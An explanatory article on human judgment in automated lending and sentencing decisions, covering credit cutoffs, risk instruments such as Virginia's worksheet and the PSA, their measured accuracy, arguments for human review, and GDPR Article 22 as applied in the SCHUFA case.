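# Human judgment in automated lending and sentencing decisions

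## How does a score become a loan refusal or part of a sentence?

Lenders and criminal courts both use risk scores, which are numbers or categories based on statistics. Lenders use them to estimate how likely an applicant is to default, meaning to stop repaying the loan, and courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. A score can affect whether an applicant gets a mortgage or whether a convicted defendant goes to prison.

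At lenders and courts, someone can usually depart from the score. This is commonly called having a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must or can act before the automated output takes effect. Decision support systems give a score or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. If no person has a real influence on the outcome, the decision is solely automated.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that the empirical work comes overwhelmingly from the United States. Several of the strongest studies also concern release before trial, where judges face a narrower question than they do at sentencing.

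### A loan application

*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), describes how a German bank processes a loan application. It is based partly on interviews with people who work in lending. Front-desk employees take the application and help the customer avoid input errors. Algorithms, typically at an outside credit bureau such as Schufa, then analyze the applicant's income, credit history, existing debts and repayment behavior. The bank feeds the resulting credit score into its own model, which calculates the risk of default and shows the result as a traffic light. Green means immediate approval, red means immediate refusal, and yellow sends the file to a risk analyst, who reviews the applicant's finances and makes the final decision.

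Front-desk employees can see the scores but have no authority over the decision when the result is clear. If the system shows a red light, the refusal may be solely automated even though the applicant has been talking to a bank employee throughout. HIIG found that banks generally use fixed if-then rules and that adaptive AI is not yet widespread in credit checks. Some employees did not know which kind of system they were using.

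Each color corresponds to a range of default probabilities, and the line between lending and refusing is the cutoff, the score at which the recommended decision changes. A simple model of the lender's interest gives its position. Let p be the probability of default, g the gain if the borrower repays and L the loss if the borrower defaults. Lending then earns, on average,

(1 − p) × g − p × L

while refusing earns nothing. Lending pays as long as this average is above zero, which rearranges to

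p < g / (g + L)

A lender might earn €600 on a loan if the borrower repays and lose €6,000 if the borrower defaults. One default cancels the gain from ten repaid loans, so the lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 600/6,600, or about 9.1 percent. If 100 applicants each have a 10 percent risk, the lender refuses them all, though 90 would have repaid. The formula doesn't include what those 90 people lose by being refused.

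Applied strictly, the rule would approve an applicant with a 9.0 percent predicted risk of default and refuse one at 9.2 percent, but default models are not precise enough to support that distinction. The lender also gains or loses little near the cutoff. The average loan earns €138 at 7 percent and loses €192 at 12 percent, compared with a gain of €468 at 2 percent and a loss of €1,380 at 30 percent. One more fact about an applicant close to the cutoff can reverse the decision, so a lender might have a person review everyone between 7 and 12 percent.

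Whether an analyst's review helps a lender depends on how risky the applicants are. Suppose a repaid loan earns €600, a default loses €6,000, and an analyst can spot a third of future defaulters but wrongly refuses about one good payer in 18. Lending to all of 100 applicants at 9 percent risk earns €600 in total. If the analyst reviews them, refusing three of the nine defaulters and five of the 91 good payers raises the total to €15,600. Among 300 applicants at 1 percent risk, the analyst saves €6,000 by catching one of the three defaulters but forgoes €9,600 by refusing 16 good payers. The lender would do better to approve all 300 automatically, even if the analyst worked for free.

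An analyst can consider relevant facts that the model lacks. HIIG gives the example of income that changes suddenly because of parental benefits. A model may treat the drop as lasting, while an analyst can see when the salary will resume and put p lower. One adviser told the researchers about parents on leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage until a colleague suggested processing the application manually. Another of HIIG's examples is property that the applicant can offer as collateral, which lowers L. If the bank could recover enough to cut its loss to €2,000, the cutoff would rise to 600/2,600, or about 23 percent.

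### A defendant at sentencing

In criminal justice the score comes from a risk assessment instrument, which consists of a questionnaire, weights for the answers and categories for the total. Virginia makes its instrument public. *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article in the journal *Judicature*, traces it to 1994, when the state legislature abolished parole and needed to control the cost of longer prison stays. Virginia adopted the instrument statewide in 2002. For larceny it now has five items: the offender's gender, age at the time of the crime, earlier felony convictions as an adult, earlier incarceration as an adult, and whether the offender was on probation or under some other legal restraint at the time of the theft.

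According to *Risk Assessment A New Approach to Sentencing Non Violent Offenders*, which describes the scheme, probation officers and prosecutors fill in the worksheet when the main offense is a drug, fraud or larceny charge and the state's sentencing guidelines already recommend incarceration.

Anyone could turn the answers into points by hand. *PSA Scoring Grids*, posted online by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, lists the points for each answer on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent American instrument for release before trial. A 21-year-old defendant might have a pending charge, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date in the past year, but no violent record and no earlier sentence of incarceration. This defendant would score 7 on the scale for new criminal activity: 2 points for age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for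 the missed date. The score on the scale for failure to appear would be 4: 1 point each for the charge and the conviction, 2 for the missed date and none for age.

In Virginia, an offender whose total is below the cutoff is classed as low-risk, and the worksheet recommends an alternative to prison, such as probation. If the total is above the cutoff, the prison term in the guidelines stands. The legislature wanted to divert 25 percent of the lowest-risk drug and property offenders who were headed for prison. The sentencing commission set the cutoff where it would produce that rate if judges consistently followed the advice, and nobody derived it by weighing gains and losses.

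Any such threshold still implies a view about which mistakes are worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative, and using the lending formula in reverse shows why. If risk were all that mattered, imprisoning everyone with a risk above 20 percent would make sense only if one new crime were as bad as four needless prison terms.

Elsewhere the score often reaches the judge in a pre-sentence report, which a probation officer usually writes about the offender's history and circumstances. In the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, the report included a score from COMPAS, a commercial instrument. The judge reads the score along with the rest of the file and the lawyers' arguments, then decides. *Assessing Risk* notes that American states have made these instruments advisory.

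A loan decision depends mostly on the applicant's probability of default, but a sentence depends on what the offender has already done as well as the probability of reoffending. On the retributive view, punishment should be proportional to blame for the past crime, and future risk is irrelevant. On the utilitarian view, punishment is justified by the crimes it prevents, whether by this offender or by others it deters. *Assessing Risk* finds that sentencing schemes with risk scores have generally adopted the legal scholar Norval Morris's compromise, "limiting retributivism", in which what the offender deserves sets the maximum sentence and risk may be considered below it.

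The two considerations can easily conflict. A 60-year-old who kills a spouse may pose almost no further danger and still deserve a long sentence. A 19-year-old shoplifter may be very likely to steal again, but under Morris's theory that likelihood could not justify ten years in prison. An offender's risk score also doesn't measure how much the sentence would deter other people. Bail is simpler in some American courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the law there requires judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

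### How accurate the scores are

A false positive is a person labeled high-risk who would not have reoffended or, in lending, a refused applicant who would have repaid. A false negative is a person labeled low-risk who reoffends, or a borrower who passes the check and defaults. Lowering the level of risk that counts as high produces more false positives and fewer false negatives, and raising it does the reverse.

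Virginia's research for its 2012 revision counted new felony convictions within three years of release. Among drug offenders, 44 percent of the higher-risk group had one, compared with 12 percent of the low-risk group. Among property offenders, the figures were 38 and 19 percent. The higher-risk groups were clearly reconvicted more often, but treating the label as a prediction of reconviction would have been wrong for about 56 percent of the drug offenders who received it and 62 percent of the property offenders.

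The overall share of correct predictions is a poor measure of an instrument's usefulness when the outcome is rare. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) report in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that police typically rearrest less than 1 to 3 percent of released defendants for a violent crime before trial. An instrument that predicted no violence from anybody would therefore be right at least 97 percent of the time but useless. An instrument that does flag people can produce many false positives. Suppose 20 of 1,000 released defendants will face a violent charge, and the instrument flags 12 of them along with a fifth of the other 980. It then flags 208 people, of whom 196 are false positives.

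Institutions also learn about only some of their errors. A bank learns which of its borrowers default but never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Similarly, a court never finds out whether a person it kept locked up would have committed a crime if released.

Researchers mostly use the AUC ("area under the curve") to compare instruments without fixing a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. At 0.65, the instrument ranks such a pair correctly about 65 times in 100.

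Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, reviewed 11 studies of six instruments for release before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the range in that review as 0.64 to 0.73. *PSA Research Summary* (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, 2021) gives a lower range for local results on the PSA, 0.55 to 0.68, depending on the place and on which of the three scales researchers tested.

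For sentencing, the main source is *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* by Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022). They searched for validation studies of 11 common instruments and found 36, with 597,665 participants in seven countries. In the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and did not involve the instrument's developers, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. For the LSI-R, which had the most such studies, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.69. Smaller studies and studies by developers typically reported higher values.

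Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues call the validity of pretrial instruments typically "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call the performance of sentencing instruments "poor to moderate", although their AUC ranges largely overlap. Fazel and colleagues chose not to grade individual AUC values in words because the published benchmarks are inconsistent. Their caution seems justified, since they also rated 14 of the 16 studies at high risk of bias. Many American studies, for instance, counted new crimes only if they appeared in one state's records. Fazel and colleagues found no eligible validation study of Virginia's instrument, although *Assessing Risk* reports that the National Center for State Courts validated it independently before the statewide launch.

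AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which a cutoff depends on. An instrument is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, about 10 percent of the people to whom it gives a 10 percent risk of reoffending do reoffend. Halving every probability would leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged, but the lender's rule would no longer work. A borrower listed at 8 percent whose real risk is 16 percent would get a loan that loses €456 on average.

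Only two of the 36 sentencing studies reported calibration, both for Static-99, an instrument for sexual reoffending. In the larger study, Static-99 predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as the researchers observed. Calibration can be tested, and *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports both calibration and an AUC of 0.71 for 1,770 people leaving prison.

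Nearly all these results come from simple statistical models. The PSA's weights appear to be regression results rounded to whole numbers, and attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it computes something close to a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working use of advanced machine learning in the field, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They suggest that complex models offer little advantage with so few inputs, mostly age, criminal history and employment. The validation figures are therefore weak evidence about newer AI systems that read whole case files.

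### Where the person stands

Judges in Virginia decide every case and use the score as advice. Desmarais and colleagues, who defend pretrial instruments, want courts to use scores this way and never as the sole basis for a decision. An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation, such as when a judge imprisons an offender whom the worksheet recommends for probation.

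The bank's risk analyst decides only borderline cases. This saves labor, but it depends on the model rating cases as borderline when its predictions are unreliable. If the model wrongly rates parents on leave as clear refusals, the system marks their application red and no analyst sees it unless somebody at the front desk asks for manual processing.

A person can also review a decision on appeal. The reviewer sees only the cases that somebody contests, and a borrower who received a loan he cannot repay has little reason to complain about the approval. The grounds for appeal can also be limited. A Virginia judge who departs from the sentencing guidelines must file a written explanation, but failing to file one is not grounds for appeal, according to *12.3 Discretionary Sentencing Guidelines*, part of a practice guide for Virginia lawyers.

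Other people monitor the system as a whole without deciding cases. Under the Code of Virginia (2023), court clerks must send the worksheets and any explanation for departing from the guidelines to the sentencing commission within five days. Commission staff then sort the judges' reasons into categories, according to the notes to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data*. In New Mexico, where 12 of 13 judicial districts had the PSA by December 2025, the University of New Mexico's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* argues that local testing remains essential because each district serves a distinct region. The university had already tested the instrument on 10,289 cases in one county, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. Poor calibration shows up only across many cases. One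 reoffense by a person with a 10 percent score doesn't show that the score was wrong, but if 300 of 1,000 such people reoffended, that would be a reason to change the instrument.

Two opposite tendencies can undermine any of these roles. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it leaves out, when other available evidence shows it is wrong. An analyst who approves an applicant at 8 percent despite a dismissal letter in the file may be showing this bias. Experimenters have studied it in many settings. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results.

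A single override rarely shows which kind of judgment produced it. A judge who sends a low-risk thief to prison may know something the worksheet omits, may distrust worksheets, or may think the theft deserves prison whatever the risk. Data on reoffending can help separate the first two explanations but cannot test the third.

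## Why keep a person in the decision?

Some arguments for keeping a person in the decision depend on people catching the model's mistakes. The rest would hold even if the model predicted default or reoffending better than any loan officer or judge.

*The right to human decision*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, reports that governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed a right to have a person with final authority review important AI decisions, such as those on housing loans and court rulings. The justification for this right is less settled. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) examined the main arguments and concluded that none supports a general right. He would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

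### Catching errors

A model works from a fixed set of inputs, which sometimes leaves out an important fact or includes a wrong record. A person who notices can correct the result. Huq retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's account of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed an automated background check and so could not get federal housing assistance. One person looked into the result and found that the check had flagged her by mistake. A bank analyst who knows when a parent's salary will resume can likewise correct a result that doesn't account for it.

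Human review improves decisions overall only if reviewers fix more errors than they introduce. When a decision has only two outcomes, every reversal either corrects a mistake or creates one. Suppose a model is right about 70 of 100 defendants and a judge reverses ten of its recommendations. If the judge picks the ten at random, about three reversals will be corrections and seven will be new mistakes, leaving 66 right. To improve on the model, more than half of the judge's reversals must be corrections. A lender that loses ten times as much on a default as it earns from a repaid loan needs a higher success rate when it approves applicants the model refused. Those loans make money overall only if more than 10 out of every 11 are repaid.

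Huq doubts that reviewers usually do this well. He cites studies in which probation officers made predictions less accurate when they overrode risk instruments. He also considers a narrower right to review, open only to people who barely miss the cutoff. Reviewers could still make mistakes, and some people whom the model had correctly refused would appeal and win. Like the bank's yellow light, narrow review would also miss anyone whom a false record puts far beyond the cutoff.

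Reviewers also need time and knowledge. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a study of human oversight in European AI law, lists shortages of both, and over-reliance on the system, among the objections to relying on people to catch errors. Reviewers' knowledge may decline as AI improves. In Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026), the British judge Lord Sales warns that people may "gradually lose the ability to know whether it has got the answer wrong". Junior lawyers develop their judgment through the research and document review that firms can now give to AI.

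If a model predicted better alone than with a reviewer, this argument would fail for loans and for the part of a sentencing decision that depends on predicting reoffending. A lender could also collect some of the missing facts, for instance by asking about parental leave on the application form. But some of the facts missing at sentencing concern blame, which a tool for predicting reoffending isn't designed to measure.

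### Considering the individual

Two men who give the same five answers on Virginia's larceny worksheet get the same score, even if one stole food and the other stole from an employer who trusted him. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgment can meaningfully serve "individual justice", the ideal of assessing each case on its own merits without comparing it to earlier cases or generalizing from them. Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms in courts conflict with law's commitment to individualized justice because their authority comes from patterns in whole populations.

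But people generalize too. A judge who expects a remorseful first offender to stay out of trouble is drawing on what earlier remorseful offenders did. Lord Sales describes a junior lawyer reading 50 cases and gradually developing a sense of which ones matter. If the complaint is only that the model considers too few facts, adding more inputs could fix that, and the argument is again about accuracy.

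Another objection is that even an accurate statistic about a group may be the wrong basis for treating someone badly. This is a fairly weak objection to refusing a loan. The lender needs to estimate how likely the applicant is to repay, and has to rely partly on how other borrowers behaved. An applicant with a 10 percent risk of default would probably have repaid, and the refusal may prevent her from buying a house. Still, the lender hasn't accused her of anything, and another lender may accept her.

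The complaint is stronger against a prison sentence, which is a judgment on what the offender did. An offender imprisoned because Virginia's worksheet puts him in the higher-risk group is there partly because of what other people did. Under Norval Morris's compromise he has less to complain about, since his crime deserves prison anyway and the score only denies him leniency. But someone must first decide what the crime deserves, which depends on facts such as whether he planned it or acted under threat. Huq accepts that a person could legitimately object to an algorithm deciding a question of moral reasoning because the method is unsuitable, even if its answers are accurate.

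Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks judging also requires emotion. He wrote in *The Daily Telegraph* in June 2026 that AI cannot empathize with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He accepts that AI can help judges manage large volumes of material, especially in complex fraud cases, but thinks someone must then check its output for accuracy and for "nuance, context and moral sensitivity".

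Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings and extends a deadline. A loan officer might learn that an applicant missed payments while nursing a dying parent. This matters to the lender mainly if it suggests the applicant is less likely to default in the future. For a judge, hardship can also reduce an offender's blame, whether or not it changes the risk of reoffending.

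Huq replies to arguments of this kind that mercy is discretionary, so a hope for mercy is a poor basis for a right. Huq also argues that facing a human decision-maker can be degrading, particularly in busy courts and welfare offices, where a powerful stranger may judge someone in minutes and may simply dislike them. A borrower might prefer entering the details of a divorce into a form to explaining them at a bank counter. These are good reasons to doubt that a human decision always shows more respect, but they don't show that a model can tell which hardships reduce blame.

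### Giving reasons

Someone who harms another person arguably owes them reasons, and must be willing to reconsider if those reasons turn out to be bad. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, including decisions on loans, modeled on due process, the legal guarantee of fair procedure. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticizes research on human oversight for usually concentrating on the professional who uses the system, and argues that the person subject to the decision also needs room to understand and question it.

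A refused borrower can use the reasons for the decision to correct a mistake or improve the next application. Ji surveys research on "recourse", which looks for explanations of what would have to change to get a different result, preferably something within the person's control. A lender might tell an applicant that paying off a €2,000 credit card debt would bring her risk below the cutoff. Software can produce that explanation, but she may still need a person if she disputes the debt or thinks the usual rule shouldn't apply to her.

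An explanation of this kind is nearly useless at sentencing, because the Virginia thief cannot change his age at the time of the crime or his earlier convictions. He needs a justification for losing his liberty that he can challenge. The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira treats this as a limit on automated judging. He argues that a court's authority to bind the parties depends on a reviewable, case-specific justification that a human judge has written and can defend (Legal Theory Blog, *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power*, 2026). In his view, a model's correlations cannot supply one, however accurate they are overall. He would allow AI to support judges as long as human-written reasoning legally decides the case.

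Some judges also think that hearing the reasons for a decision helps people accept losing. Smith's *No judicial drones* describes a 2025 study of twelve British judges, some of whom said a trial should leave the losing party able to say "I understand why I lost".

Human reasons can also be opaque. Huq notes that a defendant without legal training may find a court as baffling as an algorithm, and that a second machine may explain a model's output better than a human reviewer could. Nobody can inspect a judge's thoughts the way anyone can add up the points on Virginia's worksheet. The reasons in a judgment may also come after the conclusion. In The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of 'gradual drift' towards AI justice*, Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, warns of hidden influences that shape the answer "before the judge has fully reasoned her way towards it".

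Written reasons can be useful even when they don't fully describe the judge's thinking. If a judge says a sentence is longer because the offender planned the theft, the defense can present evidence that he didn't, and an appeal court can reverse the decision. This only works if the offender can appeal, and having a human judge doesn't guarantee that, as Virginia's rule on unexplained departures shows.

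Newer AI systems can write reasons for a decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI analyze hearing transcripts and evidence in disputed unemployment claims and recommend a ruling. A human referee signs the decision if they agree with it. If they disagree, they revise the document, which takes more work than signing, and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The plan would cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. That may be enough time to read the draft but probably not the transcript, so the referee could repeat the AI's reasons without knowing whether the evidence supports them.

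### Answering for the outcome

Another argument for a human decision-maker is that somebody must be responsible when a decision causes harm. Corrêa and colleagues note that legal liability exists to compensate victims and deter wrongdoing, and that AI systems cannot be liable because they have no legal personhood. The judiciary in England and Wales takes a similar position. A statement by its lead judge for AI, Sir Colin Birss, requires judges to review, verify and approve every AI output they use in judicial work, and the judge "remains fully accountable" (Legal Cheek, *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)*, 2026).

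The need for accountability doesn't show that a person must decide every case. A bank can be liable for its lending whether or not an analyst reviewed the file, and it can afford to pay more compensation than the analyst can. A state could also compensate people it wrongly imprisoned, but an offender also has an interest in knowing who decided that he deserved prison. An identifiable judge can face an appeal and public criticism, and in some American states voters can remove the judge from office.

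Putting a person in charge can also put the blame in the wrong place. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares some human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

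Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking too much water was flowing, they shut off the emergency pumps. Their actions made the accident worse, but managers had also ignored recurring problems with a filter, and the control room's design had misled the operators. Early news coverage focused on human error.

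In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognize her as a pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The local police chief still said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency.

None of Elish's cases concerns lending or courts. She writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Not every failure produces a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, investigators traced the error to its software and the press blamed the computer.

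A bank analyst may have only a few minutes per file and no say in how the model works, yet if her approvals lead to losses, the bank can blame her for trusting a score it told her to use. A judge has more power to reject a score and so deserves more of the blame for following a bad one, but even a judge's control can become nominal. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing head of civil justice in England and Wales, says in Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026) that a judge who has to deal with 1,000 machine recommendations will inevitably approve them under economic and time pressure. Some critics of oversight rules argue that a nominal reviewer can help agencies and software vendors avoid accountability. The need for someone to answer for a decision is therefore a reason to give a person authority over it only if that person has real control.

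### Who may punish

Some people hold that only a member of the community may impose punishment on its behalf. On this view, a criminal sentence expresses the community's condemnation as well as causing hardship, and condemnation has to come from someone who lives under the same law and can understand what it means to break it. A model isn't a member of the community, so it cannot condemn anybody, even if it always chooses the sentence a good judge would choose. The argument doesn't apply to lending, because a bank that refuses a loan doesn't condemn the applicant or speak for the public.

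Sonali Chakravarti (2026), in *AI is showing up in court cases*, makes a related case for human juries. A juror has to face the possibility of hurting an innocent person and imagine being in the defendant's position. She cites the historian James Whitman's account of medieval Christian jurors, who feared making a judgment they believed belonged to God. A unanimous verdict let twelve people share the responsibility. Chakravarti is writing about guilt, and a judge who sentences alone cannot share the burden this way, but her claim that people who punish should feel the weight of doing so also applies to sentencing.

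The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson call a similar idea "role-reversible" judgment, meaning that the person who judges could also be the one judged. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), an article against AI judges, cites their work. American constitutional law may reflect the same intuition. Huq thinks the right to a jury trial probably prevents a machine from deciding facts about guilt, but he doesn't think existing law settles the moral question.

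One objection is that a community can express condemnation through its institutions. When a legislature sets a mandatory sentence, the judge has no choice, yet most people would still say that the community imposed the punishment. A legislature might also authorize a model. Defenders can reply that a legislature condemns types of conduct in advance, and somebody still has to decide whether a particular act deserves the penalty. Even if they are right, this may show only that a person must impose the sentence, not that the person should ignore a risk score. A judge who accepts every recommendation without thinking would meet that requirement only in form.

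Lord Sumption argues, more practically, that people will accept an adverse decision less readily if it seems to come from a machine. Vos expects litigants to gain confidence in machine decisions once these prove at least as reliable as human ones. Huq similarly suggests that the desire for a human decision-maker may fade with experience. If Vos and Huq are right, this part of Sumption's case could weaken over time.

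Vos distinguishes machine decisions that both parties choose from those that a court imposes on them. He suggests that parties might choose a machine to value shares or assess damages for an injury. A loan applicant can try another lender, although that choice means little if every lender uses the same credit bureau. A defendant facing prison cannot choose another court. Because the state is using force against someone who hasn't agreed to the procedure, it has a greater duty to justify what it does.

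### The case for a fixed rule

Human discretion has drawbacks that arguments for it can obscure. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory instead of binding. Huq treats this as an experiment in adding human judgment to a simple algorithm. He cites research that found differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and that a defendant could receive six more months just for coming before a harsh judge. Some studies also found that racial disparities increased. A fixed rule would at least give two people with the same recorded facts the same result.

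The guidelines are an imperfect comparison because they recommend punishments rather than predict reoffending. Huq also acknowledges that disparity alone doesn't show which sentences were wrong, since that depends on the purpose of punishment. He considers the racial disparities between similar defendants harder to justify.

A preference for people can do harm in other ways. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine learning tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents. The human selection process that replaced it found far fewer. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarizes Huq's position as a demand for better decisions, whether people or machines make them. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reply that human flaws don't by themselves justify automation, because decisions about people involve special emotional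 and moral considerations.

A consistent rule can also err more often for one group than for another. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. In each group, an instrument labels 60 percent of the future reoffenders high-risk, and 60 percent of the people it labels high-risk do reoffend. It wrongly labels 200 of the 500 non-reoffenders in the first group, or 40 percent, but only 80 of the 800 in the second, or 10 percent. The label is equally reliable for both groups, but people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to receive it in the first. Huq points out that common measures of false positives cannot all be equal at once, and that returning the decision to people doesn't solve the problem.

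Equal treatment also depends on which similarities matter. Two loan applicants with the same chance of repaying and the same potential loss are alike in the ways that matter to a lender, so there is a strong case that a good model treats them fairly. But two thieves with the same chance of reoffending may deserve very different punishments, and a sentence based only on risk would ignore that difference. A judge can take it into account, but that doesn't justify giving two equally blameworthy thieves different sentences because they appeared before different judges.

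## When does European law entitle a borrower to a human reviewer?

A borrower who is refused a loan in the European Union can ask for a human reviewer under two laws, though neither entitles the borrower to the loan. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies when a decision with serious effects is solely automated. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive, applies whenever a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess a consumer, even if an employee makes the final decision. The directive doesn't cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000.

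### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this right applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

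A loan refusal easily meets the last condition. It usually doesn't change the applicant's legal rights, but it may stop her from buying a car she needs for work. The GDPR's preamble gives "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example of a decision the rule covers.

"Solely" is harder to apply, because any bank could put an employee at the end of an automated process. The GDPR doesn't define the word. In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines, which don't bind courts, under which a company cannot avoid Article 22 by giving a person a token role. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

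The CJEU read the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions in Article 22(1) as a prohibition, so it applies to a bank's automated refusals even if no borrower objects. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents.

Lenders will often rely on the contract exception, but it isn't obvious that automation is ever "necessary" for a loan, since a bank could pay an employee to read every application. A bank might reply that it could not then offer small loans within minutes at a price borrowers would pay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing the exception whether or not a person could have made the decision, which would settle the point in favor of companies. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*, which reproduces the EU's consolidated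 text, still shows the original Article 22 in force.

A company that relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a national law authorizes the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, and the CJEU held that these include at least the same rights. In all of these decisions, companies face tighter limits on using sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

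Article 22 therefore doesn't necessarily stop a bank from immediately refusing a loan when its system shows a red light. If the contract exception applies, a parent on leave can be refused first and then demand that a person review the decision. She might send a letter from her employer saying when her salary resumes. Under the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer should take the letter into account and must be able to reverse the result. The GDPR gives the bank a month to respond to her request, and up to two more if the request is complex. She may lose the purchase she needed the money for while she waits.

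Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, links the purpose of Article 22 to human dignity and to protecting people from becoming the mere object of a machine decision. The CJEU emphasized the particular risks of automated processing, including errors and discrimination. But Article 22 has no exception for accurate models, so a borrower can demand a human reviewer even if the reviewer is likely to predict default less accurately than the model.

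### When producing a score is itself a decision

The *SCHUFA* case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. OQ asked the bureau for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions.

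The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a credit score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

The answer mattered because SCHUFA calculated the score and the lender decided on the loan. Someone subject to a solely automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information. The lender might owe it but could not provide it, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The CJEU concluded that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in legal protection and risk letting companies circumvent Article 22.

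The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to contract with someone. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that a person will repay. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and its effect on OQ was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court's findings, a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

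The prohibition in Article 22 can therefore apply to a credit bureau that doesn't make lending decisions itself. SCHUFA needed an exception to keep producing such scores. The Wiesbaden court thought that only one provision of German data protection law could provide that exception, and it had serious doubts about the provision, which regulates the use of scores but not their production. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the provision qualified.

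The CJEU didn't specify in its judgment how much reliance is enough. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU took its description of lenders' behavior from the Wiesbaden court. If another court found that a lender often approved applicants with poor scores, it could reach the opposite conclusion about that lender's use of the same bureau's scores.

### An employee who approves every refusal

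If a bank employee signs a refusal for every applicant with a poor SCHUFA score, her signature doesn't take the score outside Article 22. She plays no part in calculating the score, and a bank that refuses everyone with a poor score is drawing strongly on it. OQ could therefore demand an explanation from SCHUFA even if a bank employee had signed her refusal.

The bank's refusal is a separate decision, and the CJEU did not have to decide whether it was also solely automated. Under the 2018 guidelines, the refusal would be solely automated if the employee saw only the score or needed a manager's permission to depart from it, but not if she read the applicant's bank statements, had the authority to approve the loan and agreed with the score on the merits.

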